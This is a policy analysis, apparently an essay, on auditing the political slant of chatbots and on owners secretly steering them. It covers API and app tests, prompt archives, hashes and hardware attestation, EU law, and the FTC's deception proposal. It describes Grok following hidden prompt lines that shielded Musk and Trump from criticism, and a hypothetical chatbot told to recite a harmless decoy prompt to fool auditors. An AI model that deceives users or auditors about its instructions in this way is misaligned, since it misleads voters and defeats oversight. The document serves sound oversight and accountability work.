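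Convovo's October 2026 election study shows how much a chatbot's responses can differ between the API and the app. Its headline figures, 92% Republican for Grok 4.7 and 97% Democratic for GPT-6.1 Sol, come from the API. 林 reports that the Grok and ChatGPT apps both refused to answer when Convovo asked them the same question.

The headline percentages need some care even as a description of the API, because they leave out refusals. Convovo collected 1,437 answers from each model, of which Grok refused 375 and GPT 313. As a share of all answers, Grok chose a Republican 66% of the time and GPT chose a Democrat 75% of the time. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) presents its figure as a share of races, but it is a share of answers, excluding refusals. The two models favor opposite parties whether or not refusals are counted. Grok chose a Democrat only 86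 times, and GPT chose a Republican only 29 times.

The question also pressed the models harder than most voters would, giving them only the name of an electoral race and telling them not to hedge. The results show which candidate each model picks when it has to choose, but an app's instructions or filters can keep users from ever seeing that choice.

OpenAI told TechCrunch that API tests don't represent the experience of using ChatGPT, according to 林. Convovo's own check of the app supports this. But the reply covers only people who use ChatGPT. Other companies build products on the API with their own system prompts, and their customers may get something closer to what Convovo saw. The reply also holds only while the app keeps refusing to state a preference. If an owner dropped the instruction to refuse a week before an election, the model's preference would appear in the app at once, but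 a survey through the API would show no change.

An app that refuses one blunt question may still influence people's choices. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots were recommending candidates on the eve of the midterms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat who had 61 candidates for governor to choose from. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. His request is much more natural than Convovo's, and an auditor who wants to know what chatbots tell voters should include similar ones.

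#### What the researchers couldn't see

Convovo added no system prompt of its own, but every request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 words) that the researchers had not written. 林 reports that they could neither read nor remove this text.

The unseen text may be harmless, since Grok had web search switched on and a description of the search tool could easily be that long. It could also contain rules about which sources to trust. Such rules would matter here because Grok refused to choose in most races once Convovo had switched search off and listed the candidates. Nobody outside the company can tell what the text contains. Convovo's result therefore describes Grok 4.7 together with its search tool and some unknown instructions, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

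Search also lets outsiders affect the answers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points. If Grok's answers started to favor a different candidate in October, the cause might be a campaign that rewrote its website rather than anything the owner did.

#### Testing real accounts

To test ChatGPT as people use it, Princeton researchers had 160 users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts in the last days before the midterms, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Each user asked the questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.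 Two AI graders scored the answers from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans), without information about which were personalized.

Asking twice with memory off showed how much the answers vary on their own. Personalized answers differed from unpersonalized ones by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than two unpersonalized answers differed from each other. Memory also moved the answers a little toward the user's own party. The answers differed in emphasis, not in tone or sources. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

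This effect is far smaller than the one GPT-5.5 showed on abortion, where the averages for strong liberals and strong conservatives were 3.6 points apart on a scale of 0 to 10. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed. In the abortion experiment, users declared their views in the same conversation and pressed for an opinion. In the Princeton test, ChatGPT could draw only on its memory of earlier chats. The questions also differed, and only the Princeton test included ChatGPT's own system prompt. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls its figures preliminary.

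An auditor's fresh account has no memory, so its survey results would not change if the owner changed how ChatGPT uses stored information about users. The Princeton design fills this important gap for a monitoring program, but recruiting 160 people each time is expensive.

#### Tests of accuracy

Some of the best-known election tests don't measure political direction. For example, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, checked answers to practical questions about voting. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete information 89% of the time, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 66% for Grok 4.3, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 61% for Muse Spark. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

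ISD judged that 12% of the responses could mislead people in a way that affects their ability to vote. Such responses are a more immediate danger to a voter than a slight political slant, and it is easier to prove a date wrong than most political answers.

An owner could shift a chatbot's politics a long way without affecting its accuracy score. A one-sided answer about rent caps can be accurate in every sentence, and a wrong polling date hurts voters of both parties. Grok and Claude are only two points apart on this test, although Claude mostly answered conservatives on abortion and Grok gave even liberals a restrictive answer. The scores also apply to an app only if it runs the same model with the same search tool.

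### What to save before a version disappears

Once a company withdraws a model, its saved answers are the only evidence of how it behaved. *Peering inside political AI*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), explains that the 2024 election was the first after language models became widely available. The MIT team collected 16 million answers during that campaign. Later researchers can reanalyze those answers, but they can't collect them again or ask the same models new questions.

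The Grok comparison has a gap because Timoneda's February 2026 archive did not include users who revealed nothing about themselves. The July tests included them, and Grok 4.3 refused 98% of those users on the first question. Nobody can now find out how Grok 3 would have treated them, so we can't tell whether Grok's default behavior also changed.

| What to save | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
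| Every turn of every conversation, including refusals word for word | Grading the answers again under a different rule |
| The date, the place, the app or API, the type of account and the memory setting | Repeating the test under the same conditions |
| The model name and settings that the API reports | Telling an announced new version from a silent change |
| The system prompt published that day | Matching a change in the answers to a change in the text |
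| The search terms and links in each answer | Separating a change in the model from a change on the web |
| The number of input tokens in each request | Noticing when hidden instructions get longer or shorter |

Saving the full text of refusals takes almost no effort and makes a large difference. If the February archive had recorded only scores, with every refusal entered as a 5, the two versions of Grok would look nearly identical and nobody could have corrected the mistake.

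The token count is useful because the company can't easily hide it from customers who pay by the token. An auditor who sends the same short question every day, with the same tools switched on, should get the same input count before any search results are added. If Grok's 1,240 extra tokens became 1,400 overnight, the auditor would know that someone had changed the hidden text, even without being able to read it. The auditor would miss a replacement of exactly the same length.

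Publishing the archive lets other people correct how the results are reported. Convovo released its code, individual answers and record of refusals, so 林 could recalculate the 92% and 97% figures and explain what they left out.

Models that anyone can download are the exception, because someone who keeps a copy of Gemma 4 can put new questions to it in ten years, with any system prompt. For Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, the auditor has to guess in advance which questions will matter. So it makes sense to cover many topics lightly, including some that nobody is arguing about yet, and to run the full set of user identities whenever a new version comes out. The abortion script took only 250 conversations per version of Grok, few enough to repeat at every release.

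Auditors need separate records of the app, because it may not show the model's exact version or the number of tokens. Screen recordings from several accounts are better than single screenshots, since they show the whole conversation and any sources the app displays. If an owner later objects that an API test doesn't represent the product, an auditor can answer with those recordings.

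## How could owners' disclosures be made complete and checkable?

A company's disclosure would be complete if it included every instruction its software gives the model, and checkable if outsiders could confirm that the software uses that text. A legal duty to publish would help make disclosures complete. Ways to check them range from a dated fingerprint of the text to chips that certify which software is running. European Union law already gives regulators and some researchers a way to examine the largest services, but it doesn't require any company to publish a system prompt.

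### The case for compulsory publication

After Grok's "white genocide" replies, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *Make The Prompt Public* (2025). It argues that the system prompt is the easiest place to bias a chatbot, and that nobody could do so unnoticed if the company had to publish the prompt. Publication would also expose well-meant mistakes. In 2024, Google's image generator added Black and brown people to pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers because its prompt asked for different genders and ethnicities. The prompt then told it not to reveal the guidelines.

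The AI Futures Project wants governments to consider mandating disclosure, and argues that a mandate in one large market would be enough because anyone can read a prompt published there. This argument holds only if the company uses the same prompt everywhere. Software can fill in a prompt template differently for each country, so a French law might reveal only the prompt used for French users.

A law would also have to define "prompt" broadly. The AI Futures Project mentions a suggestion that the South Africa instruction reached Grok through a peripheral tool. If so, publishing the main prompt would not have revealed it. A useful definition would cover any text the owner adds to a conversation, including search instructions, reminders and text the software inserts into a template's blanks.

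Trade secrecy is a weak objection to disclosing consumer chatbots' prompts, since Anthropic has published Claude's since 2024 and competitors can read leaked copies of most of the others. Business customers have a stronger case for secrecy, because a bank's prompt may describe its internal procedures and a small firm's prompt may be most of its product. Lawmakers could limit the duty to disclose to consumer chatbots with millions of users.

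Publishing a system prompt can also help people misuse a chatbot, because anyone who knows the exact wording of a restriction can look for a way around it. The AI Futures Project accepts that a company shouldn't publish a list of the most dangerous bomb-making techniques, even if the list exists to keep the model off the subject. It would let the company redact such a passage, provided the company explained why and outside experts confirmed that the passage contained nothing else. The experts' check is essential, because an owner could otherwise hide a political instruction in the redacted text. Lawmakers could also forbid redacting any instruction about politics, news sources or named people. Such a ban would have covered the line that shielded Musk and Trump in February 2025, which concerned all three.

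The most serious objection, which the AI Futures Project concedes, is that owners would move their steering into training, where there is no written instruction for a journalist to quote. Training takes weeks or months, so it poorly suits a chief executive acting on impulse, but a company that planned ahead could use it to steer a model without revealing anything in its published system prompts. The group therefore also wants companies to publish their "spec", the document that sets out the values they train a model to follow.

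A company could still publish one spec and train on another. The AI Futures Project relies on ordinary corporate law to deter this, arguing that regulators, investors and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. It would also protect whistleblowers, as Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed, so that an employee told to train toward a secret spec could report it and collect a reward. An owner who wanted to avoid lying could instead publish a spec too vague to violate. Compulsory publication would still make secret steering slower and require more people to know about it, because retraining a model to favor a party takes a team, while one person can edit a prompt.

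### Checking that the published prompt is the one in use

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's essay asked what would stop an "EvilCorp" from publishing a pleasant prompt and using a nasty one. The nasty prompt could instruct the chatbot to recite the pleasant one to anyone who asked, so questioning the chatbot would not show which prompt it was using.

The weakest safeguard is automatic publication. In July 2025 Willison urged xAI to make its public collection update itself whenever a new prompt went live, saying that copying by hand was "clearly not adequate for the job". The software that sends a new prompt to the servers would also post a dated copy, so staff couldn't forget to publish it or paste it incorrectly. But xAI's staff believed the retired lines behind Grok's antisemitic posts were gone, so to catch them the software would have to copy the text after the servers had assembled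 it. A dishonest company could also build a second route that skips the publishing step.

A time-stamped hash prevents a company from secretly rewriting its archive later. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, typically 64 characters long, that anyone can calculate with a public formula. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same one. The company sends the hash to an outside party, which records the time. When the company later releases the prompt or gives it to a court, anyone who has the text can recalculate the hash and see whether the text has changed.

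Because a hash doesn't reveal the text, a company could also use one to commit itself to a prompt it wants to keep secret for now. It should add some random characters first, or someone who suspected the wording could hash a guess and see whether it matched.

A hash proves that a text existed by a certain time, but not that any chatbot used it. A dishonest owner could deposit two hashes every morning, one for a fair prompt and one for a slanted prompt, and later produce whichever text suited it. A numbered public log would make this riskier. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, the owner can't remove one without being noticed, and an auditor can demand the text for every entry.

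Outsiders can check whether the company uses the published prompt by comparing answers. They ask the app a set of questions, ask the same model those questions through the API with the published prompt, and run a permutation test on the two sets of answers. EvilCorp's recital trick fails against this test because a secret instruction that shifts political answers shifts them only in the app.

Detecting small effects this way takes many answers. A gap of five percentage points can take about 1,600 answers from the app and as many from the replay to detect reliably, four times as many as a gap of ten points. Search results, memory, filters or a slightly different version of the model can also cause a gap, even when the disclosure is complete. The company could rule out most of these causes by stating the version and letting auditors switch search and memory off. Auditors would still miss an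 instruction that applies only to users in Texas in October unless they tested from there during that month.

An auditor with access to the company's production systems could read the chatbot's instructions directly instead of inferring them from its answers. The auditor would draw a random sample of logged conversations, remove the users' words to protect their privacy, and compare what is left with the published text. The comparison would reveal text inserted into the prompt's blanks, tool instructions, and lines that only some users receive. If a secret instruction goes into 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that contains it. For an instruction in 0.1% of conversations, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The audit could still miss instructions, because the company keeps the logs and could leave some servers out.

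Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the company's logs. Some chips can calculate a hash of the software as it loads and sign it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The user's app sends the question only if the signature is valid and the hash is on a public list. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, for its AI servers in 2024. A chatbot company could include the system prompt in the software that the chip hashes, so that every user's app would confirm that the published prompt was in place. The check would not cover search results, because they differ with every question, and users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

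Applied to Grok's troubles of 2025, the methods would have done roughly this:

| Method | "White genocide" edit (May) | Retired lines (July) | Searches for Musk's views (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic publication | Wording public at once, unless the editor also bypassed the publishing step | Caught only if the software copied the assembled text | Nothing to publish |
| Time-stamped hash | Would confirm the wording if xAI ever released it | Would confirm the wording xAI later gave | Nothing to hash |
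| Live answers against a replay | Clear mismatch | Clear mismatch | No mismatch if the replay could search too |
| Inspection of production systems | Text found in the logs | Text found in the logs | No instruction to find |
| Hardware attestation | Apps would reject the altered prompt | Apps would reject the altered prompt | Everything would pass |

The last column shows no successes because Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's posts apparently came from training. Attestation can prove which weights are running, but not what political leanings someone trained into them.

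### Limits inside the company

Internal controls can stop an edit before any user sees it. The most basic is approval by two people, which works best when software enforces it by blocking any prompt that lacks two signatures. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that someone got around xAI's review process in May 2025, so software evidently did not enforce that process.

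A company can also log who proposed each edit, who approved it and why, in a record those people can't alter. This would provide evidence of intent, which outside tests can't. If someone had logged the reason for Grok's July instruction on media bias as "Musk unhappy with the answer on political violence", auditors wouldn't have to infer the motive from the timing.

But approval rules mainly protect an owner from employees. The owner can usually find two people willing to sign, so the rules do little to protect users from the owner unless someone the owner can't fire, such as an outside auditor, must approve political edits or can at least read the log.

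Published behavior rules also limit owners, because critics can hold a company to a standard it chose for itself. OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda. Anthropic's "constitution" is the official successor to the training document that a user extracted from Claude Opus 4.5. According to Willison, it is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. It requires Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

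An auditor who finds one-sided answers about rent caps in ChatGPT can therefore point to the rule they break without first defining neutrality. But the rules are weak evidence of how the model was trained. Timoneda notes that the people who rate answers apply such rules together with their own judgment, across tens of thousands of prompts. The model can therefore be slanted even if the rules are fair.

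What a spec says about the owner deserves the closest reading. The AI Futures Project contrasts a spec that requires a model always to obey the chief executive with one that requires it to follow company decisions only when they go through normal procedures and are ethical and legal. If both companies had to publish their specs, outsiders could at least object to the first one before the model was powerful enough for that rule to matter.

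### What became of xAI's 2025 promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent unreviewed edits, and monitor Grok around the clock. The company presented publishing the prompts as a way to win users' trust, according to CNBC Africa.

xAI published prompts for about six months, with the July gap. xAI's GitHub page, as it stood in September 2026, gives November 18, 2025, as the date of the last update, a few weeks earlier than the December date in the Future of Life Institute's index. Nobody can blame a neglected GitHub account, because the company had updated three other projects there on September 10, including the code that ranks posts on X. By then people had been using Grok 4.3 for months.

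xAI's promise to review prompt changes didn't prevent the next serious failure, less than eight weeks later, when a code update sent Grok the retired instructions. Reviewing proposed prompt edits wouldn't necessarily catch this, since nobody had proposed one. Outsiders also couldn't judge whether the new checks addressed the original weakness because, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out, xAI didn't explain how an unauthorized person had gained access to the prompt in May or why nobody had noticed at first.

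Monitoring failed on the same night, since Grok ran on those instructions for 16 hours. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes four people working 42 hours each, so the safety team could not have monitored Grok around the clock alone, though a separate team may have been responsible for monitoring.

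xAI had set itself no deadline, invited no outside check and faced no penalty for stopping. Anthropic's archive rests on the same kind of goodwill, and has simply lasted longer.

### Access for outside testers

Publishing an old prompt is of limited use once the model it ran on is no longer available. On May 15, 2026, xAI removed Grok 3, the original Grok 4 and several other models from its API, after giving customers about ten days' notice (Willison, 2026). A developer at SpeechMap, which tests how chatbots handle controversial requests, complained of having just spent time and money moving to one of the withdrawn models, which xAI had released only the previous November. Since the removal, nobody outside xAI has been able to run the July 2025 prompts on the original Grok 4, which launched that month.

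Storing a model's weights is cheap, though running them takes expensive chips. Companies could reasonably compromise by loading each retired version for a few scheduled weeks a year and letting researchers question it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't entitle outsiders to test them.

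Companies could also offer researcher accounts. These would run the same software as the consumer app, display the exact model version, let the tester set a location and a memory of past chats, and permit automated questions. But a company might make its chatbot behave better on these accounts than it does for everyone else.

Social media companies already provide special access for researchers, but that access has had large gaps. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026) describes research in which Bekavac and Palmieri used fake accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections to record everything that Instagram and TikTok showed those accounts. They then requested the same posts through the companies' official research tools. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable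 within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political content.

Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had also collected posts through accounts that looked ordinary. A chatbot auditor also needs to be free to use such accounts, to check that they get the same answers as the researcher account.

An outside evaluator working inside the company with an employee's permissions could read edit logs and raters' guides that outside tests will never reveal. The evaluator could also check the history of political instructions every few months. Timoneda writes that no outsider checks the political content of these systems, although their owners can change it without notice.

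### What EU law provides

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, according to a summary in a Council of the European Union document.

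These articles don't address publishing prompts, but regulators and auditors could use them to obtain one. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a service's algorithms work. The EU's rules for DSA audits, reproduced by Eurlexa, include "tests and substantive analytical procedures" among an auditor's techniques, so an auditor could ask Grok 1,000 political questions and rerun the prompt that X hands over. Bekavac and Palmieri report that auditors have mostly checked whether procedures exist, and that X switched auditors after receiving the first round's only critical report. Under the DSA, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors little reason to look for problems.

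#### Grok on X

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists these risks as illegal content such as sexualized images, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being, but doesn't include political steering.

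The Commission is examining whether X should have submitted a special risk report before deploying Grok features with a critical impact on the platform's risks. If it finds that X should have, regulators could argue that rewriting Grok's political instructions before an election also requires such a report. X would presumably reply that editing a few sentences doesn't create a new feature.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports so far mentions Grok as a risk. After examining the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that the chatbot is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Until the Commission rules on whether such assessments are required, a platform can avoid assessing its chatbot's politics by omitting the chatbot from its reports.

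#### Data for researchers

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes to data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Researchers can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, or apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status and seek data that isn't public. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* lists the conditions for vetting, which include belonging to a research organization, being independent of commercial interests and disclosing who funds the work. Those conditions would exclude most of the people who documented Grok's changes in 2025, among them newspaper reporters, an independent blogger and anonymous users of X. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that even academics face significant legal, technical and organizational barriers.

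The public route suits Grok unusually well, because its replies on X are public posts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes how X plans to fix this. X promises free access and faster decisions, and will stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape public posts (collect them with their own software). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the plan insufficient.

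If X keeps its word, a university team could collect Grok's replies every day and have a proper record of the next strange episode, rather than just screenshots. The team should save replies immediately, because many of Grok's worst ones in 2025 disappeared soon after people noticed them, and Bekavac and Palmieri found that posts platforms had removed were among the least likely to reach researchers. This method would not capture conversations in Grok's own app, which are private.

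#### ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It called the chatbot a "hybrid service" that answers people's prompts, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI must comply with the added duties by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

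Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the DSA's duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the duties also cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching. If both kinds of answer depend on the same system prompt, a risk assessment of search that ignored the prompt would be incomplete. Once the duties apply, a vetted researcher could request the dated history of ChatGPT's political instructions. OpenAI might dispute that a prompt counts as data, and a ruling on that would affect auditors across Europe.

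The DSA's approach restricts free expression in a way that a simple duty to publish doesn't. An owner who has to publish a prompt can still put any opinion in it, but a duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" gives officials some say over which political answers count as harmful, and the people applying it may have their own political views.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires companies that make general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, show regulators the documentation on request, and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include harm to democratic processes, according to the Act's preamble.

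These duties could help with steering through training, which no prompt disclosure reveals. A regulator who suspected that a company had trained a model on politically selected material could ask how it chose the data. But the public gets only the summary, which describes the sources broadly and won't show what instructions the raters received. The duties also cover the model but not the system prompt, which is part of the product built around it. A company could therefore document its model fully and soon afterwards change the chatbot's politics by editing the prompt.

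## Can US law restrain owners without letting the government choose the opinions?

US law can probably punish an owner who makes a false and checkable claim about a chatbot's instructions. It is harder to apply when officials have to decide which political answers are accurate. A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, comes close to giving officials that job. Under the proposal, released on July 1, 2026, a company that secretly steers its chatbot toward an ideology may be deceiving its customers. There is no public sign so far that the FTC has finalized or enforced the policy.

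### The FTC's argument

The proposal grew out of a dispute over state laws rather than Grok's behavior. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC answered almost four months late, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). The FTC (2026) announced a 2-0 vote. No commissioners from the opposing party remained at the time.

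The argument in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has four steps:

1. AI companies market their products as accurate and helpful, with slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket".
2. Users therefore expect a chatbot to aim for truthful answers, within the limits of the technology.
3. A company that secretly steers the answers toward an ideological goal defeats that expectation.
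4. It may therefore violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, whatever its motive.

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains "material" as affecting what the consumer does or decides about the product. The FTC doesn't have to show that any customer was fooled.

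Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, points out that the legal theory covers what a company claims about its chatbot, not what the chatbot says. A company could build a chatbot as left-wing as it liked, provided it didn't promise otherwise. But the FTC finds an implied promise of neutrality in nearly all AI marketing, so nearly every company that steers its chatbot's politics would need a disclaimer.

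That second step is the weakest. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, uses the FTC's own rules to rebut the theory. Sayyed directed the agency's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and supports parts of the proposal. Under the FTC's 1983 statement on deception, vague boasts that nobody takes literally are "puffery" and don't count as promises. If an implied promise isn't clear from the advertisement, the agency needs outside evidence, such as surveys, that people understood it that way. The FTC's main evidence is a figure showing that users accept more than 90% of AI answers without checking them. Sayyed notes that this is evidence of how much people rely on chatbots, not of what they believe about how companies train them.

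The FTC also concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. It needs to separate hidden objectives that deceive people from those that don't, and it admits in a footnote that the line may be hard to draw. Its one clear case is a system forced to put a single ideological goal above everything else. Few owners would write an instruction that crude. For example, an owner might tell the chatbot to give most weight to the interests of renters, which would leave it free to mention the objections to rent caps. The FTC's footnote wouldn't settle whether the company had to disclose that instruction.

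#### Disclaimers and honest mistakes

A company can avoid liability by telling users what it has done, but the notice has to be prominent enough to change what they expect. One sentence in the terms of service is not enough. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), even a notice users see once may fail if later marketing leaves them with the old impression. The FTC exempts hallucinations, the false statements a model produces because of its technical limits, but a company could still be liable for misstating how often they occur.

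Disclaimers work badly for a chatbot whose owner sincerely believes that its slant is the truth. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that declares a Catholic worldview and also advertises that it "tells you the truth". A secular user might find those claims contradictory. If so, the disclosure might not protect the company, and the FTC would come close to judging a religious doctrine.

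#### Colorado's law

The FTC cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a state law that encourages deception. Colorado replaced the original version in May 2026, and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) covers the revised one, which takes effect in January 2027. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC is concerned that AI companies might adjust their products' outputs to avoid lawsuits, because the law can make them liable for discriminatory results when customers use those products. The FTC argues that companies may be deceiving users if they don't disclose the adjustments, and that federal law overrides a state law that requires deception.

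This doesn't follow, because a company can obey both laws by adjusting its system for Colorado and disclosing the change, which the FTC itself accepts as a cure. Moriarty adds that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, when he was Virginia's solicitor general, called the legal doctrine the FTC now needs "incoherent". The Colorado law also has little to do with political steering, since it concerns bias in decisions about things like housing, jobs and loans.

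#### Where the proposal stands

The public comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final version would not bind the courts. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue. Judges would also have little precedent to draw on. In March, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) found that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases about AI appeared to have reached a decision on the merits.

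### Would the theory reach Grok?

Of the political edits to Grok's system prompt, the February 2025 line that protected Musk and Trump from critical sources best fits the FTC's theory, because users had no sign that anything was missing. Musk had promoted Grok as a "maximum-truth-seeking AI" since at least 2024, according to *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026).

"Truth-seeking" is probably puffery, because no court can measure how hard a chatbot seeks the truth. The FTC also quotes xAI's description of Grok as a companion for "unfiltered answers". That word is more useful to a prosecutor, because an instruction to discard certain sources is literally a filter. xAI could reply that everyone understands "unfiltered" to mean rude. The FTC would also need evidence that the company was using the word in February 2025, not just when the agency wrote its footnote.

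xAI blamed that edit on an employee who had acted without asking. This might not help it much, since the FTC doesn't have to prove a motive. On the other hand, it is hard to describe a line as the company's hidden objective if nobody in charge approved it.

The strongest case against xAI is that it broke an explicit promise. In May 2025 the company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, but the retired lines that Grok used in July never appeared there, and the updates later stopped. Anyone can check whether xAI kept the promise. The FTC normally presumes that explicit claims are material, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. xAI would answer that the July lines were an accident and that few customers choose a chatbot because of its GitHub page. A court could decide the case without forming any view about South Africa,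 the media or Elon Musk.

| Grok in 2025 | Claim it may contradict | Likely to mislead a reasonable user? | Main weakness of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line protecting Musk and Trump (February) | "Truth-seeking", "unfiltered" | Yes, because the answers looked normal | The slogans are vague |
| "White genocide" edit (May) | The same slogans | Doubtful, because most of the replies were plainly off the subject | xAI withdrew it within about a day |
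| Published lines on media bias and political correctness (July) | The same slogans | Less likely, because the text was public and Musk sold Grok as an alternative to "politically correct" chatbots | The FTC would have to argue that GitHub is too obscure to count as disclosure |
| Retired lines behind the antisemitic posts (July) | The promise to publish every change | Yes, for anyone relying on the public prompts | Apparently an accident |
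| Searches for Musk's views (July) | "Truth-seeking" | Yes, unless the user read the search steps | Nobody has shown that xAI intended it |

An outside audit could supply much of the evidence on the first part of the deception test, from dated prompts, replays and saved replies. These don't show what users expected, but an auditor could study that with a copy test, a method used in advertising cases. One group of people would see xAI's real advertisement and another would see a version without the slogans. Both would then say whether they thought the company had told Grok to ignore criticism of its owner, and whether knowing this would change how they used it. If the two groups gave the same answers, the slogans had probably created no special expectation.

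The FTC can also get evidence that no outsider can. Section 6(b) lets it demand information from companies without first accusing them of anything, and Sayyed suggests using that power to find out whether they steer their models.

#### The company in the footnote

The FTC has shown little interest in this test case. Its proposal mentions xAI only in a footnote on marketing, for the "truth-seeking" slogan, although xAI's edits are the best-documented example of the conduct it describes. The proposal's main evidence that anyone is secretly training a model to distort facts is a Fox News report about remarks by an Anthropic employee. According to Sayyed, its examples all run in one direction, toward "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology". Jindia and colleagues, writing for the advocacy group Free Press, describe Grok's conduct at length and argue that the proposal serves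 an agenda that Musk shares. They also oppose using the FTC's theory against Grok, because that would raise the same constitutional problems.

The omission makes it harder to believe that the FTC would apply the theory evenly, though it doesn't refute the theory itself. An agency worried about hidden steering in general would have started with the company that admitted to it.

### Is a chatbot's slant protected speech?

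Groups that often disagree about technology policy have opposed the statement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's dislike of state AI laws, but its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) rejects what it calls "algorithmic speech policing". The most detailed criticism is *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group.

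The three groups argue that the FTC has no unaltered model to protect, because a model becomes a usable chatbot only after its developer chooses which answers to reward. Individual facts in a reply can be right or wrong, but asking whether a whole chatbot is "accurate" makes no more sense than asking whether a search engine is.

The FTC can't use an untouched, truthful model as its standard, but a deception case can also compare a product with what its maker said about it. Suppose two companies secretly tell their chatbots to favor renters. One advertises "the truth about housing", and the other advertises "we give our assistant no instructions on housing policy". A court would have to decide the truth about rent caps to rule against the first company, but would only have to read the prompt to rule against the second.

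Sayyed recommends that the FTC limit itself to verifiable claims, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources the company named, and not regulate the viewpoint of an answer. The agency would treat every hidden objective the same way, whatever its politics.

#### What the Supreme Court has decided

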